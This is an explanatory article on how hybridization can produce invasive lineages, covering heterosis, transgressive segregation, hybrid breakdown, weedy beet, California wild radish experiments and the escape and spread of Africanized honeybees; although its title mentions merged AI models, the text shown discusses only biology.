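# Hybridization as a source of new invasive lineages, from Africanized honeybees to merged AI models

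## What hybridization is and why it might create invaders

Hybridization is interbreeding between species, or between populations of one species that have long been separate. It is common in nature, but most of it produces no lasting population, because hybrids are often sterile or weaker than their parents. A few hybrids, however, have spread across whole estuaries or continents, sometimes displacing their parent species. Biologists call an organism invasive when it can establish itself, increase and spread without human help in places where it was absent before. The hybridization-invasion hypothesis is that hybridization can make a lineage (a line of descent that keeps its distinguishing traits across generations) invasive, or more invasive than its parents.

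Much of the hypothesis's appeal is that it might explain two puzzles about introduced species. Many stay rare or local for decades before they spread, and many take hold only after several introductions. *Hybridization as a Stimulus for the Evolution of Invasiveness in Plants?* (Ellstrand and Schierenbeck 2000), the usual starting point for later work on the subject, opens with both puzzles.

For the delay they relied on the ecologist Ingo Kowarik, who in 1995 reviewed 184 invasive woody species with known dates of first cultivation in Brandenburg, the German state around Berlin. The mean delay was 131 years for shrubs and 170 years for trees. Brändle and Brandl (2012) point out in *The time lag between introduction and escape from cultivation* that Kowarik counted the years from first cultivation to the first record of the plant growing wild. Among the 53 Brandenburg species that Brändle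 and Brandl analysed, this delay ranged from 29 years for black cherry to 415 for peach. Other researchers measure the delay between escape and the start of rapid spread, which is not quite the same puzzle.

Delays like the one in the ditch do occur, but they are less common than biologists used to say. In *Invading plants remain undetected in a lag phase while they explore suitable climates* (2024), Robeck, Essl and colleagues used dated herbarium specimens (dried, labelled plants in museum collections) to examine 5,711 cases of a plant species becoming established in one of nine regions. They corrected for how many alien plants botanists had collected each year, since a burst of collecting can look like a burst of spread. They found a lag in 35% of cases, lasting 40 years on average. The longest was 320 years, for sycamore maple in Britain. Biologists have also recorded lags in animals,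 including birds, fishes and reptiles, according to *Microbiome transfer from native to invasive species may increase invasion risk* (2024).

The evidence on repeated introductions is more anecdotal. Ellstrand and Schierenbeck give the examples of the European starling and the house sparrow, the most successful invasive birds in North America, both of which became invasive only after several releases.

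### Genes, chromosomes and hybrid generations

A gene is a stretch of DNA that influences one or more traits, and it usually exists in several versions. Genes sit on chromosomes. Most animals and many plants carry two sets of chromosomes, one from each parent. When the organism makes eggs, sperm or pollen, the matching chromosomes pair up, swap segments and separate, so each egg, sperm or pollen grain receives one complete set with a new mix of both parents' versions.

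When two populations cross, each individual in the first hybrid generation, or F1, inherits one set of chromosomes from each population. If the parent populations are fairly uniform, F1 individuals look much alike. Crossing F1 individuals with each other produces the F2. Each F1 parent shuffles its two sets when it reproduces, so every F2 individual gets a different combination, and some combinations never existed in either original population. Selection therefore has far more variation to act on in the F2 than in the F1.

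A hybrid can also mate with one of the parent types, which is called a backcross. Each backcross to the same parent type halves the expected share of ancestry from the other parent. That share is a half in the F1, a quarter after one backcross, and (1/2)^(n+1) after *n* backcrosses. These figures are averages across the genome, and natural selection can preserve a useful gene while the rest of the foreign ancestry disappears. Introgression is the lasting entry of genes into a population through backcrossing.

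All this assumes that the hybrids are fertile. If the parents' chromosomes differ too much, they fail to pair properly, and the eggs or pollen end up with missing or extra pieces. The mule is a familiar example of a sterile hybrid. Frozen Evolution's *Interspecific hybridization can cause chromosomal incompatibility* describes crosses that do well at first but lose viability and fertility in later generations and backcrosses, because chromosomes from the two species separate irregularly. Sterile plants can still spread if they grow from fragments of stem or root, as many plants do, including about half of the hybrid invaders that Ellstrand and Schierenbeck collected. A sterile hybrid may also double its chromosomes, which gives each one a matching partner again and can produce a fertile new species in a single step.

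Mixing between populations of a single species, which geneticists usually call admixture, follows the same rules, but sterility is rarer, so the F2 and later generations tend to be plentiful. It is also much harder to notice, since the parents may look identical and only DNA reveals the mixture. Ellstrand and Schierenbeck saw no reason to treat it as a separate phenomenon, but they expected the genetic distance between the parents to matter. Offspring of near relatives gain nothing from the cross, while very distant parents produce unfit offspring or none, so parents at an intermediate distance are the most likely to produce an invader.

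### Born or made?

The hypothesis builds on the older question of whether invaders are "born" or "made". A born invader arrives with what it needs and spreads because the new place lacks its enemies or suits it well, whereas a made invader evolves the ability to invade after it arrives.

There is good evidence that many invaders were equipped to invade from the start. A species that has invaded one region is likely to invade another. Biologists have also reversed some invasions by importing a natural enemy, as with prickly pear in Australia and Klamath weed in the American Pacific Northwest, which suggests that those plants had needed only to escape their enemies. But Ellstrand and Schierenbeck thought the two puzzles were hard to reconcile with this as a general explanation, because a species already equipped to invade should do so fairly soon, and on its first introduction.

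The idea that hybridization creates invaders grew out of work on evolution in general. In 1954 the botanists Edgar Anderson and G. Ledyard Stebbins argued that crosses between differently adapted populations could produce "new adaptive systems, adapted to new ecological niches". They also saw that human activity could bring together species that geography had kept apart. Abbott (1992), in *Plant invasions, interspecific hybridization and the evolution of new plant taxa*, applied the argument to introduced plants. He listed ten cases in which a non-native plant had crossed with another species, native or not, and produced a new kind of plant. Some of the new plants stayed local, but most spread far beyond their place of origin. Abbott and Milne (1995), in *Origins and Evolutionary Effects of Invasive Weeds*, sorted the possible outcomes by their genetics: a new variety or subspecies that has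 absorbed foreign genes by introgression, a new fertile species with the same number of chromosome sets as its parents, or an allopolyploid, a species with more than two chromosome sets that come from two different species.

Abbott wrote about the origin of new plants, some of which happened to be invasive. Ellstrand and Schierenbeck set out to explain invasiveness itself, extended the argument to mixing within species, and supported it with 28 plant examples. Some later citations overstate their claim. Their title ends in a question mark, and they wrote that only a fraction of hybridization events would produce an invader and that invaders could also arise in other ways. For instance, a single mutation seems to have made rose clover invasive in California.

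### What the hypothesis explains, and what else could

On this account, the delay is the time it takes for a cross to happen and for selection to sort the offspring. Two related plants that arrive in different valleys must first spread far enough to meet. After that, a hybrid that reproduces clonally can succeed quickly because it can keep a good combination of genes intact from the first generation. A fertile hybrid can take longer because it passes through many generations in which selection picks a few good combinations from many poor ones. Repeated introductions matter because each may come from a different source, and a single shipment seldom contains both parents of a useful cross.

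Ellstrand and Schierenbeck also predicted from this that invaders from mixed sources would be more genetically diverse than the populations they came from. Biologists had generally expected invasive populations to have little genetic variation, since a few founders carry only a small sample of the variation at home. Two weeds that fit the prediction are *Echium plantagineum* in Australia and cheatgrass in North America. Each was introduced more than once and is more variable within populations than in its native range. This is good evidence that mixing occurred, but it doesn't show whether the mixing made either plant a worse weed.

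Both puzzles have competing explanations that don't involve hybridization. More introductions bring more individuals, which biologists call propagule pressure. *Unveiling a potential threat to forest ecosystems* (2024) notes, in connection with garlic mustard in Korea, that this alone strongly affects whether a colony survives. Robeck and colleagues favour climate as the explanation for the delay. Among 553 lagging invasions with enough records to test, 81% occupied a measurably different climate once they began to expand, as if the plants had first landed somewhere marginal and later reached somewhere better. The same species often lagged in one region but not in another, which suggests that local circumstances matter more than the plant's inherent traits.

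Robeck and colleagues removed records filed under hybrid names before their analysis, so their study did not test hybridization. Still, one entry in their data fits the hypothesis poorly. Common cordgrass, which arose from a cross in Europe, had the longest lag of any species on New Zealand's North Island, at 48 years. That cross happened before the plant arrived, so the delay needs another cause. Brändle and Brandl, who called the support for the hypothesis unconvincing, found that having a native relative in the region made no difference to how soon a woody plant escaped from cultivation. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because a native relative is a possible mate but may also share pests and compete for the same ground, and these effects could cancel out.

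Recent studies of mixing within species disagree as well. Cat's-ear, a dandelion-like weed, has colonized nearly half of the Korean peninsula in a few decades. *Multiple introductions of divergent lineages and admixture conferred the high invasiveness in a widespread weed* (2024) concludes that mixing among divergent sources played a significant part. For Palmer amaranth in China, *Dynamic Genetic Changes Reveal: Intra-Lineage Diversity, Not Admixture, Explains Amaranthus palmeri's Success in China* (2025) attributes the plant's success to diversity within lineages rather than mixing between them.

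### Transport and disturbance

One way people contribute to hybridization is by transporting species. In more than a third of Ellstrand and Schierenbeck's 28 plant cases, people had introduced both parents to the place where they crossed, and in another quarter they had introduced one parent to the other's native range. Nearly all of these introduced parents came from a different continent.

The other contributor is disturbance, an argument that goes back to Anderson. Suppose one parent grows in wet meadows and the other in dry woodland. Their hybrids, being intermediate, do poorly in both habitats, where they compete with a well-adapted parent. If someone fells part of the wood and half drains the meadow, some of the land no longer suits either parent especially well, and the hybrids can grow there. All 28 of the hybrid lineages occur at least partly in places that people have disturbed,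 though Ellstrand and Schierenbeck themselves warned against making too much of this, because botanists visit roadsides and fields more often than remote habitats. *Hybrid watermilfoil lineages are more invasive and less sensitive* extends the argument to weed control, since a lake treated with herbicide is also a new environment in which an unusual hybrid may do better than its parents.

### Ancestry, performance and cause

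Writers on hybrid invaders often fail to distinguish three claims that need different evidence. The ancestry claim is that an invader descends from a cross. The performance claim is that the hybrid does better than its parents. The causal claim is that the invasion would not have happened, or would have been weaker, without hybridization.

Establishing a plant's ancestry usually takes DNA evidence, because a plant may look intermediate between two species without being a hybrid. Ellstrand and Schierenbeck excluded about two dozen suspected hybrids, mostly because appearance was the only evidence. But we can learn little about a plant's success from its ancestry alone. Meadow knapweed in eastern North America is a thorough mixture of two introduced species, with many advanced-generation hybrids, and *Associations between genomic ancestry, genome size and capitula morphology* leaves for future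 work whether the mixture gives the plants any advantage.

Whether a hybrid outperforms its parents can depend on which parent it is compared with. *Hybridization, cryptic diversity, and invasiveness in introduced variable-leaf watermilfoil* reports that hybrids of this water plant, which was introduced to the northeastern United States, were significantly larger than plants of one pure lineage of the species but no larger than plants of another. *Plant Invasion Research in Russia* reports that *Bidens × decipiens*, a cross between a native European bur-marigold and an invasive American one, is less competitive than its American parent.

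The causal claim is the hardest to establish, because a hybrid can have mixed ancestry and outgrow both parents but still have spread for another reason, such as gardeners planting it along roads. Causation can also run the other way. A plant that is already spreading meets more relatives, so a successful invader may acquire hybrid ancestry because it spread. Ellstrand and Schierenbeck's test for inclusion was that the new lineage had replaced a parent or moved into a habitat where neither parent grew. Meeting that test is evidence about ancestry and, loosely, about performance. It shows that the cross came before the invasion, which is necessary but not enough to show that the cross caused it.

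The case is stronger when researchers can trace the trait that matters to one parent. Sugar beet is a biennial, and farmers harvest the root before the plant flowers. When growers raise the seed near the Mediterranean, wild annual beets pollinate some of the plants. The resulting hybrids come up in northern European fields looking like the crop, but they flower and set seed in their first year. Farmers can't sell their woody roots, which also damage harvesting machinery. These hybrids combine the cultivated parent's appearance with the wild parent's annual life cycle, which lets them persist as weeds.

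## How hybrid offspring can exceed both parents

Weedy beets succeed by combining traits that their parents had separately. A cross can also produce offspring that outdo both parents through heterosis, transgressive segregation or the loss of harmful mutations. Heterosis, or hybrid vigour, is the advantage an individual gets from carrying two different versions of many genes. It peaks in the first generation (F1) and fades if the hybrids reproduce sexually. In transgressive segregation, trait values outside the range of both parents appear in the second generation (F2) and later. Transgressive segregation and the loss of harmful mutations depend largely on the reshuffling of genes in later generations, and their effects can last.

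### Heterosis

Harmful mutations are often recessive, so they do damage only in an individual with two copies. In a small, isolated population, chance can spread a mildly harmful mutation until every member has two copies. Another isolated population will have accumulated a different set of harmful mutations. When the two populations cross, each F1 individual receives a working version of a gene from one parent wherever the other supplies a faulty one.

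Suppose two parent lines are each fixed for ten such mutations, none of them shared, and each mutation reduces fitness by 5%. Fitness here means survival and reproduction relative to a plant with no harmful mutations. If the effects multiply, each parent's fitness is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. An F1 plant has one working copy of each of the 20 genes, so its fitness is 1.00, about two-thirds higher than either parent's.

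The F2 loses more than half of the F1's advantage, although the population still contains the same gene versions in the same proportions. For any one of the 20 genes, an F2 plant has a one in four chance of inheriting two faulty copies, so each gene multiplies average fitness by 1 - 0.05/4. If the genes are inherited independently, the F2 average is (1 - 0.05/4)^20, or about 0.78. Crossing the F1 back to either parent gives nearly the same average.

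With random mating and no selection, the average stays at 0.78 in later generations. If every plant fertilizes itself, generation after generation, the average falls back to about 0.60, because each line ends up with two faulty copies of about half the genes.

Hovick, Campbell and colleagues (2012), in *Hybridization Alters Early Life-History Traits and Increases Plant Colonization Success*, describe how hybrid vigour faded in lettuce. F1 hybrids between cultivated lettuce and prickly lettuce, a weed, germinated, survived and set seed better than both parents. By the third and fourth generations, the hybrids outperformed the weed only in germination, and this advantage no longer made their populations more productive.

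A hybrid plant that reproduces asexually can keep the F1's fitness indefinitely. Some hybrids, including the knotweeds, spread from pieces of stem or root. Others, such as certain serviceberries, form seed without fertilization, so each seedling is a genetic copy of its mother. Chromosome doubling restores fertility and lets a hybrid keep its vigour even when it reproduces sexually, because every egg or pollen grain then carries a full set of chromosomes from each parent species.

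Most of the invasive hybrids that Ellstrand and Schierenbeck collected can preserve heterosis in one of these ways, and they were surprised at how rarely other biologists had considered this explanation. But cloning also preserves any useful new combination of traits, so a hybrid invader being clonal doesn't show that heterosis made it invasive. Common-garden experiments, in which researchers grow hybrids and parents side by side, can help settle this. Ellstrand and Schierenbeck knew of only one such experiment among their 28 cases, on the succulent *Carpobrotus* in California. The hybrids did show heterosis, though Hovick and colleagues note that they outweighed their parents only in certain habitats.

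### Getting rid of harmful mutations

Reshuffling can remove the harmful mutations that heterosis only hides. In the example above, many generations of self-fertilization produce lines that each have an even chance of losing or keeping each of the 20 mutations. About 41% of lines end up with fewer than the ten that each original parent had, and about 2% end up with five or fewer, which gives them a fitness of at least 0.77. Only about one line in a million is free of all 20. A line with few mutations breeds true, so it keeps its advantage over the parents without carrying two versions of any gene.

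Ellstrand and Schierenbeck proposed that this gain might be enough to make a lineage invasive, especially if it invades by replacing a parent. The gain should matter most where the parent populations have long been small and isolated. They knew of no experiment that had tested the idea. A test would require measuring the burden of harmful mutations in a hybrid lineage and in both of its parents.

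### Combining the parents' traits

In weedy beet, much of the useful combination depends on a single gene. *A new polymorphism on chromosome 6 associated with bolting tendency* describes its two versions, *B* and *b*. Beets with two copies of *B* send up a flowering stem once the days are long. Beets with two copies of *b*, including the crop, first need 10 to 14 weeks of cold. Plants with one of each are less predictable, and those that flower without cold do so later than *BB* plants.

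When a *BB* wild beet pollinates a *bb* crop plant, all the seeds are *Bb*. If these plants flower in a farmer's field and pollinate one another, a quarter of their offspring will be *BB* and reliably annual. After only two generations, a plant with much of the crop's ancestry can therefore have the wild parent's life cycle. Once such plants shed seed, they are hard to remove. *Betacyanins and Betaxanthins in Cultivated Varieties of Beta vulgaris L* dates the first report of fertile annual beets in the crop to 1970, in Great Britain, and describes how seed builds up in the soil of unmanaged fields.

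Some weedy beets, however, are not hybrids. In *Weed Beets*, Ford-Lloyd and Hawkes also include crop plants that grow from leftover seed or roots, and beets that grow on waste ground.

### Transgressive segregation

A trait such as height usually depends on many genes. Suppose four independently inherited genes affect height, and each has a "plus" version, written as a capital letter, that adds a centimetre per copy. One parent is *AABBccdd* and the other is *aabbCCDD*. Each has four plus copies, so they are equally tall. The F1, *AaBbCcDd*, also has four and is no taller.

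In the F2, each of a plant's eight gene copies is equally likely to be plus or minus. On average, out of 256 plants, 70 have exactly four plus copies, 93 have more and are taller than both parents, and 93 have fewer and are shorter than both. One plant in 256 is *AABBCCDD*, which is four centimetres taller than either parent. If it fertilizes itself, its offspring will be equally tall.

Unlike heterosis, this leaves the average at four plus copies. The wider spread becomes an advantage only through selection. If only the 93 tallest plants reproduce, the next generation averages about 5.5 plus copies, which puts the typical plant above both original parents.

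The result also depends on how the alleles are divided between the parents. If one parent had been *AABBCCDD* and the other *aabbccdd*, no F2 plant could have been taller than the tall parent. Two species that look alike can therefore produce more extreme offspring than two that look very different, if they reached the same height through different genes.

Ellstrand and Schierenbeck give the example of a hybrid between two European violets. In central Germany, it has colonized pine forests polluted with lime-rich dust, where neither parent had established itself. Wild sunflowers in North America provide better evidence, although they are not recent invaders. Three sunflower species of hybrid origin live on sand dunes, desert floors and salt marshes. Experiments with new crosses indicate that selection on extreme traits helped the species' ancestors colonize these places.

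A hybrid population also has more genetic variation for selection to use. Ellstrand and Schierenbeck found that hybrid radish and rye in California and the German violets were all much more variable than their parent species. They conceded that the argument is awkward, because variation belongs to a population and selection acts mainly on individuals. They also pointed out that plants that colonize newly disturbed ground are generally no more variable than plants that arrive later. But variation does affect how fast a population can respond to selection. When researchers selected radishes for age at reproduction, hybrid lines evolved faster than those of the weedy parent.

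### California wild radish

Radish is one of the few cases in which researchers have tested later-generation hybrids in the field. Cultivated radish and a related weed, jointed charlock (*Raphanus raphanistrum*), had both reached California by the 19th century. They crossed, and their descendants are now a common weed called California wild radish. Hegde, Nason and colleagues (2006), in *The Evolution of California's Wild Radish Has Resulted in the Extinction of Its Progenitors*, found that the hybrid had replaced both parents in the wild there. Its fruits are heavier than those of either parent, a transgressive trait, but Hegde and colleagues thought its success probably came from a new combination of parental traits rather than from genetic variability as such.

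Campbell, Snow and Ridley (2006), in *Weed evolution after crop gene introgression*, remade the cross by pollinating charlock from a Michigan field with pollen from either charlock or a crop variety called Red Silk. In 2002 they used the seedlings to start four charlock and four hybrid populations on Michigan farmland, at least a kilometre apart. They tilled, fertilized and weeded the plots each spring but otherwise left the plants alone. The charlock and hybrid populations grew at similar rates and reached between about 13,000 and 109,000 plants.

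After three years, the researchers collected seed and grew it in two gardens, one in northern Michigan and one at Riverside in southern California. They called these plants the fourth generation, although some may have come from older, dormant seed. The Michigan garden also included new first-generation plants.

| Garden and generation | Plants | Seeds per plant | Flowers per plant | Fertile pollen |
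|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, first | Hybrid | 879 | 641 | 59% |
| Michigan, first | Charlock | 746 | 383 | 81% |
| Michigan, fourth | Hybrid | 685 | 558 | 71% |
| Michigan, fourth | Charlock | 767 | 382 | 86% |
| California, fourth | Hybrid | 1,080 | 737 | 71% |
| California, fourth | Charlock | 401 | 209 | 84% |

In California, the hybrids made 2.7 times as many seeds as charlock (the abstract's "270% greater" overstates this) and were 22% more likely to survive to reproduce. In Michigan, where the hybrids had always grown, the fourth generation made about 11% fewer seeds than charlock. The difference in seed output between first-generation hybrids and charlock was not statistically significant.

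Hybrids flowered more heavily than charlock in both gardens and in both generations. Campbell and colleagues thought this consistency made transgressive segregation an unlikely cause, and suggested useful crop genes or heterosis instead. In Michigan the hybrids' lead in flowers fell from 67% in the first generation to 46% in the fourth, as expected if heterosis were fading. But the remaining lead could come from either cause, because helpful crop genes would persist, and some heterosis should also persist for many generations since radishes can't fertilize themselves.

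The experiment is a limited model of the Californian invasion. All the charlock came from one place in Michigan, and the crop parent was not grown in the gardens. The growing conditions also differed in more than climate, since the Michigan plants grew with oats in bottomless pots while the California plants grew in open soil.

Later trials at Riverside and Irvine compared five populations of California wild radish, a hybrid up to 150 generations removed from the original cross, with its parents, represented by four crop varieties and by charlock from Denmark, Mexico and Rhode Island. Across the trials, 96% of the hybrids flowered and set seed, against 81% of the charlock. On survival and seed output combined, the hybrids did better than both parents at Riverside in 2005 and 2006 and at Irvine in 2006, although their lead over charlock at Riverside in 2006 was only 20%.

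The hybrid populations also ranked differently from one trial to another. In 2006, the San Mateo County population produced the fewest seeds of the five at Riverside and the most at Irvine, and its seed production differed more than tenfold between the sites. This gives some support to the idea, which Hegde and colleagues had played down, that variation among populations helps the weed occupy many habitats.

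Hovick and colleagues tested whether the hybrids would also do well somewhere they had never invaded. They took seed from the Michigan populations to a pasture in southeast Texas and sowed nine seeds in each of 156 small plots. They sprayed half the plots with herbicide beforehand to reduce competition, and gave none of them water or fertilizer. Hybrid plots produced roughly two and a half to three times as many seeds as charlock plots, but for different reasons than in California. More of the hybrid seedlings came up and survived to flower, though the individual plants were no larger or more fertile than charlock. The hybrids also came up sooner, half of them by day 23 compared with day 60 for charlock, which gave them a head start on the summer heat and on competing plants.

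Hovick and colleagues suspected that the early start came from the crop, which people have bred to germinate quickly. Their greenhouse data support this only weakly. Crop seedlings emerged after 3.5 days on average, but hybrids took 11.2 days and charlock 11.5.

These trials make a good case that the cross improved performance in some places. It is less clear whether the cross was necessary for the invasion. The same two species also hybridize in Europe, where the offspring are not invasive. Charlock itself became a farmland weed worldwide, and *Weed evolution* (2018) concludes that the weed most likely evolved from native wild charlock, without a cross. *Phenotypic selection in weedy radish and its bidirectional crop–weed hybrids* (2026) attributes the North American weed's invasiveness to genes from charlock, but also describes weedy radish as one of the worst weeds of cereal and oilseed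 crops in Argentina. If the Argentine plants turn out to have no charlock ancestry, radish can become a serious weed without it.

### Hybrid breakdown

The reshuffling that produces unusually good hybrids also produces bad ones, usually in greater numbers. When fitness drops after the F1 generation, biologists call it hybrid breakdown. One cause is incompatibility between genes that evolved separately. Suppose a population splits in two, and a new version of gene *A* spreads in one half while a new version of gene *B* spreads in the other. Each works well with the genes around it, but the two may work badly together, because they have never occurred in the same organism and selection has had no chance to remove bad combinations.

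If such a pair does harm only in plants with two copies of both new versions, every F1 plant is unharmed and one F2 plant in 16 is harmed. With ten independent pairs of this kind, the F1 is still unharmed, but about 48% of F2 plants (1 - (15/16)^10) are harmed by at least one pair. An F1 that looks healthy is therefore a poor guide to the health of its descendants. In some cichlid fishes, for example, F2 hybrids do markedly worse than both the F1 and the parent species.

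Selection can sometimes restore some of the fertility that hybrids lose. Charlock and cultivated radish differ by an exchange of segments between two chromosomes, which is why so much of the F1's pollen was sterile in Campbell and colleagues' experiment. By the fourth generation, the gap in pollen fertility between hybrids and charlock had shrunk by about a third. In crosses between field mustard and oilseed rape, F2 and backcross plants are less fit than their parents on average, but some individuals are just as fit, according to *Gene Flow and Hybridization Potential Between GM/NGT Crops and Conventional Varieties* (2026). Those few may matter most for an invasion, if they can reproduce without losing their combination of genes.

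### How far apart should the parents be?

Ellstrand and Schierenbeck expect parents at an intermediate genetic distance to make the best hybrids. This follows from how these benefits and harms grow with distance. The number of harmful mutations that a cross can hide increases roughly in proportion to the number of genetic differences between the parents. The number of possible clashes increases roughly with the square of that number, because each new difference can clash with every earlier one. Ten differences make 45 possible clashes, and 20 make 190.

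In the simplest version, the logarithm of a hybrid's fitness relative to its parents is *bd* - *cd*², where *b* and *c* measure the strength of the benefit and the cost. Fitness rises to a peak at a distance of *d* = *b*/(2*c*) and then falls, and at twice that distance the hybrids have lost their whole advantage. The formula alone can't be used to locate the peak for any real pair of species, because *b* and *c* differ from one group of organisms to another and are very hard to measure.

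The evidence for the hump is mixed. In *Patterns of Performance Variation Between Animal Hybrids and their Parents*, Muraro, Falaschi and Ficetola (2022) pooled 982 comparisons between animal hybrids and one of their parents. On average the hybrids performed about as well as the parents, but results varied enormously among studies. F1 hybrids were indistinguishable from the parents overall, while F2 and later generations did slightly worse, as hybrid breakdown would predict. Among genetically identified hybrids, crosses between species did worse than crosses within a species, which fits the far side of the hump.

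However, Muraro and colleagues found no relation between hybrid performance and the time since the parent species had diverged. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they had dates for only some of the species, and a million years spans far more generations for an insect than for a large mammal. A straight-line regression could also miss a peak in performance at intermediate divergence times, because the rise before the peak would cancel the fall after it.

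Genetic distance between the parents does not seem to predict novel traits in hybrids either. *Non-additive genetic effects induce novel phenotypic distributions in male mating traits* pools data on F1 males from 39 pairs of animal species, more than half of them fruit flies. In 65% of the pairs with usable data, at least one mating trait, such as genital size or a feature of the song, had an average outside the range of both parents. Genetic distance made no significant difference to how often this happened. Hybrids of more distant parents varied more among themselves but were less likely to have traits larger than those of both parents.

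These are F1 animals, so their novel traits come from interactions between the two parents' gene versions within one individual, not from transgressive segregation, which starts in the F2. The 65% is also a generous count, because a pair qualified with a single trait in either direction. The same paper cites an earlier analysis in which Thompson and colleagues found a figure of 20% and likewise no effect of distance. That analysis covered plants and animals and excluded traits closely tied to fitness.

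A new trait is not necessarily useful. Hybrid males more often had traits smaller than those of both parents when the reverse cross, in which the mother's and father's species were swapped, produced no living offspring. The most likely explanation is that many of these males were developing badly.

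## The Africanized honeybee: escape from a breeding programme and spread

The best-known case of hybridization in an invasive animal occurred within a single species, the honeybee *Apis mellifera*. It is native to Africa, Europe and the Middle East, and biologists divide it into more than 25 subspecies, or regional populations with their own appearance and habits. European settlers began taking their bees to the Americas in the 1600s or earlier. The bees flourished in North America but did poorly in tropical Brazil, where they depended on beekeepers to survive. In the 1950s Brazil produced no more than 8,000 tonnes of honey a year, according to A.B.E.L.H.A.'s *Apiculture in Brazil*.

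### Kerr's breeding programme

Warwick Kerr, a Brazilian geneticist, wanted to cross these European bees with African ones and select offspring that made plenty of honey in the tropics and were reasonably gentle. He knew that African bees stung readily, but their high yields attracted him. *The African Bees* (Kempff Mercado, 1973) mentions a published report of 15 selected African colonies that averaged 131 kg of honey a year. *Warwick Kerr Answers* (Bradbear, 1993) says that Kerr had meant to go to Africa to study stingless bees, and that the agriculture minister encouraged him to bring back 100 honeybee queens.

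Kerr made the trip in 1956. Schneider, DeGrandi-Hoffman and colleagues report in *The African Honey Bee* (2006) that 46 of the 132 queens he collected from Pretoria in South Africa survived their introduction to Brazil, as did one of six from Tanganyika, now part of Tanzania. None of his queens from Angola, Mozambique or Bloemfontein survived. Biologists then called the bees *Apis mellifera adansonii* but now assign them to *A. m. scutellata*.

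Other writers give different totals. Bradbear reports that 63 live queens reached Brazil, while Kempff Mercado reports that colonies there accepted 49. These counts may come from different stages, since a colony often kills an unfamiliar queen.

### The escape

In the usual account, 26 queens escaped in 1957 after someone removed the queen excluders from their hives. An excluder is a grid with gaps wide enough for workers but too narrow for a queen. Honeybee colonies reproduce by swarming, in which a queen leaves with some of the workers to found a new nest, and an excluder can prevent this.

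The number of escaped queens and the date of their escape are well supported. The bee biologist Charles Michener, citing a 1974 letter from Kerr, reports that 26 queens escaped near Rio Claro, in São Paulo state, in 1957. Kempff Mercado also reports that 26 colonies swarmed. In the late 1960s, Time magazine put the number of escaped queens at 11, but that figure has little support elsewhere.

The role of the excluders is less certain. Kempff Mercado writes only that the colonies grew so fast that 26 of them swarmed, and Michener mentions "swarms or absconding colonies" (a colony absconds when all its bees abandon the nest). Neither mentions excluders. Tew (1987), in *Africanized Honey Bees*, writes that 26 colonies got free of "restricting devices" for reasons nobody fully understood. A later account, Bad Beekeeping Blog's *Dr Warwick Kerr, the “Man Who Created Killer Bees”, has died* (2018),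 says that a technician removed the excluders by mistake. That may well have happened, but the early accounts don't confirm it.

Some sources also disagree about the dates and location of the import and escape. Unicamp, a Brazilian university, dates Kerr's African trip to 1957, and Tew dates the start of the whole project to that year. An import in 1956 and an escape in 1957 fit the evidence better. Time's *Danger from the African Queens*, published in September 1965, placed the import nine years earlier. Kempff Mercado locates the colonies at Piracicaba, where Kerr worked until 1958, but Soares, in *Abelhas africanizadas no Brasil*, places the quarantine apiary at Camaquã, near Rio Claro.

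A more important dispute is whether the release was wholly accidental. Moore, Wilson and Skinner (2015) argue in *Africanized Bees* that it was not, relying on Kerr's own 1967 paper. They say Kerr reared African queens, inseminated them with sperm from Italian drones (males) and distributed the bees to beekeepers in southern Brazil. Schneider and colleagues also report that people handed out African queens, and that African bees were introduced to South America on other occasions. The swarming at Rio Claro may still have been an accident, as Kempff Mercado insists, but it was not the only source of the invasion.

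More than 26 bees contributed genes to the founding population, because the escaped queens had mated before they left Africa. A queen mates with about a dozen drones and stores their sperm for life, so the 26 queens could have carried sperm from around 300 African males.

### From São Paulo to California

The bees reached Paraguay in 1964 or 1965 and the north-eastern Brazilian state of Maranhão by 1968. Kempff Mercado estimated that they were advancing about 230 km a year to the north and 150 km a year to the west and south. He expected them in Panama by 1975, but Caron, who helped to capture the first swarm there, dates the capture to 1982 in *Africanised honeybees in the Americas*.

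Aguilar‐Aguilar, Lobo and colleagues (2024), in *Dominance of African racial ancestry in honey bee colonies of Mexico*, date the first detection in Mexico to 1986, near the Guatemalan border, but Kono and Kohn (2015), in *Range and Frequency of Africanized Honey Bees in California (USA)*, say the bees were in the country by 1985. The first known swarm in Texas was found on 15 October 1990, according to Morse, in *Killer Bees*, who thought others had probably crossed the border unnoticed. The bees reached California and Puerto Rico in 1994, and those in Puerto Rico later became gentle.

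Schneider, DeGrandi-Hoffman and Smith (2004), in *The African Honey Bee*, report that the bees spread 160 to 500 km a year in the American tropics, and Aguilar‐Aguilar and colleagues give 100 to 300 km a year for the journey from Brazil through Central America. The 300 to 500 km a year often given in popular accounts is the fast end of the range. The arrival dates suggest that the spread accelerated. The bees took 25 years to get from Rio Claro to Panama's border with Colombia, roughly 4,700 km in a straight line, or about 190 km a year. They covered the next 3,000 km, to southern Texas, in eight years, or about 370 km a year. Habitat may be part of the reason, since Michener noted that the bees spread faster in dry savanna than in tropical forest.

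The bees spread more slowly and erratically in the United States. *Reexamination of honey bee Africanization in Mexico and other regions* (Payró de la Cruz, Valencia Domínguez and colleagues, 2025) describes a present range from the central and southern United States to northern Argentina, with cold winters the most likely limit at both ends. *Killer bees can be dangerous for people, pets* (Acosta, 2026) describes the bees as common across Arizona. Caron (2002) reported that Chile, west of the Andes, still had no Africanized bees.

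### Traits behind the takeover

European honeybees have to survive the winter, so they build large nests and fill them with honey. African bees can often forage all year, but they face more predators and unpredictable rain. They store less honey and put more of their food into raising young. Schneider and colleagues report in their 2006 articles that African bees give two to four times as much of their comb to brood as European bees do, and that their workers develop in 18.5 days instead of 21. An African colony produces 3 to 12 swarms a year, compared with 1 to 3 for a European colony.

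This difference compounds quickly, because each swarm founds a colony that can swarm in turn. In the American tropics, the number of African colonies can grow 16-fold in a year, while wild European colonies in temperate regions manage three- to sixfold at most. At those rates, 26 colonies would become about 6,700 in two years if they were African, and at most about 900 if they were European. Real populations don't sustain such growth for long, and some of the gap must come from comparing tropical with temperate places. (Moore and colleagues turn the 16-fold growth into 16 swarms a year, which is a different and much less plausible claim.)

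African colonies are also more mobile. They will nest in small cavities or in the open, and when food runs short or something disturbs them, they often abandon the nest and fly a long way to find another. This probably helped the front move so fast.

Rapid growth lets African bees fill areas without honeybees, but much of the Americas already had European bees, and there drones matter. African colonies raise more drones than European colonies do, and African drones also drift into European hives, where their presence may suppress the rearing of European drones. A young European queen is therefore likely to meet mostly African males on her mating flight. Researchers have proposed other mating advantages, such as queens preferentially using African sperm, but Schneider and colleagues concluded in 2004 that only the advantage in numbers had conclusive support.

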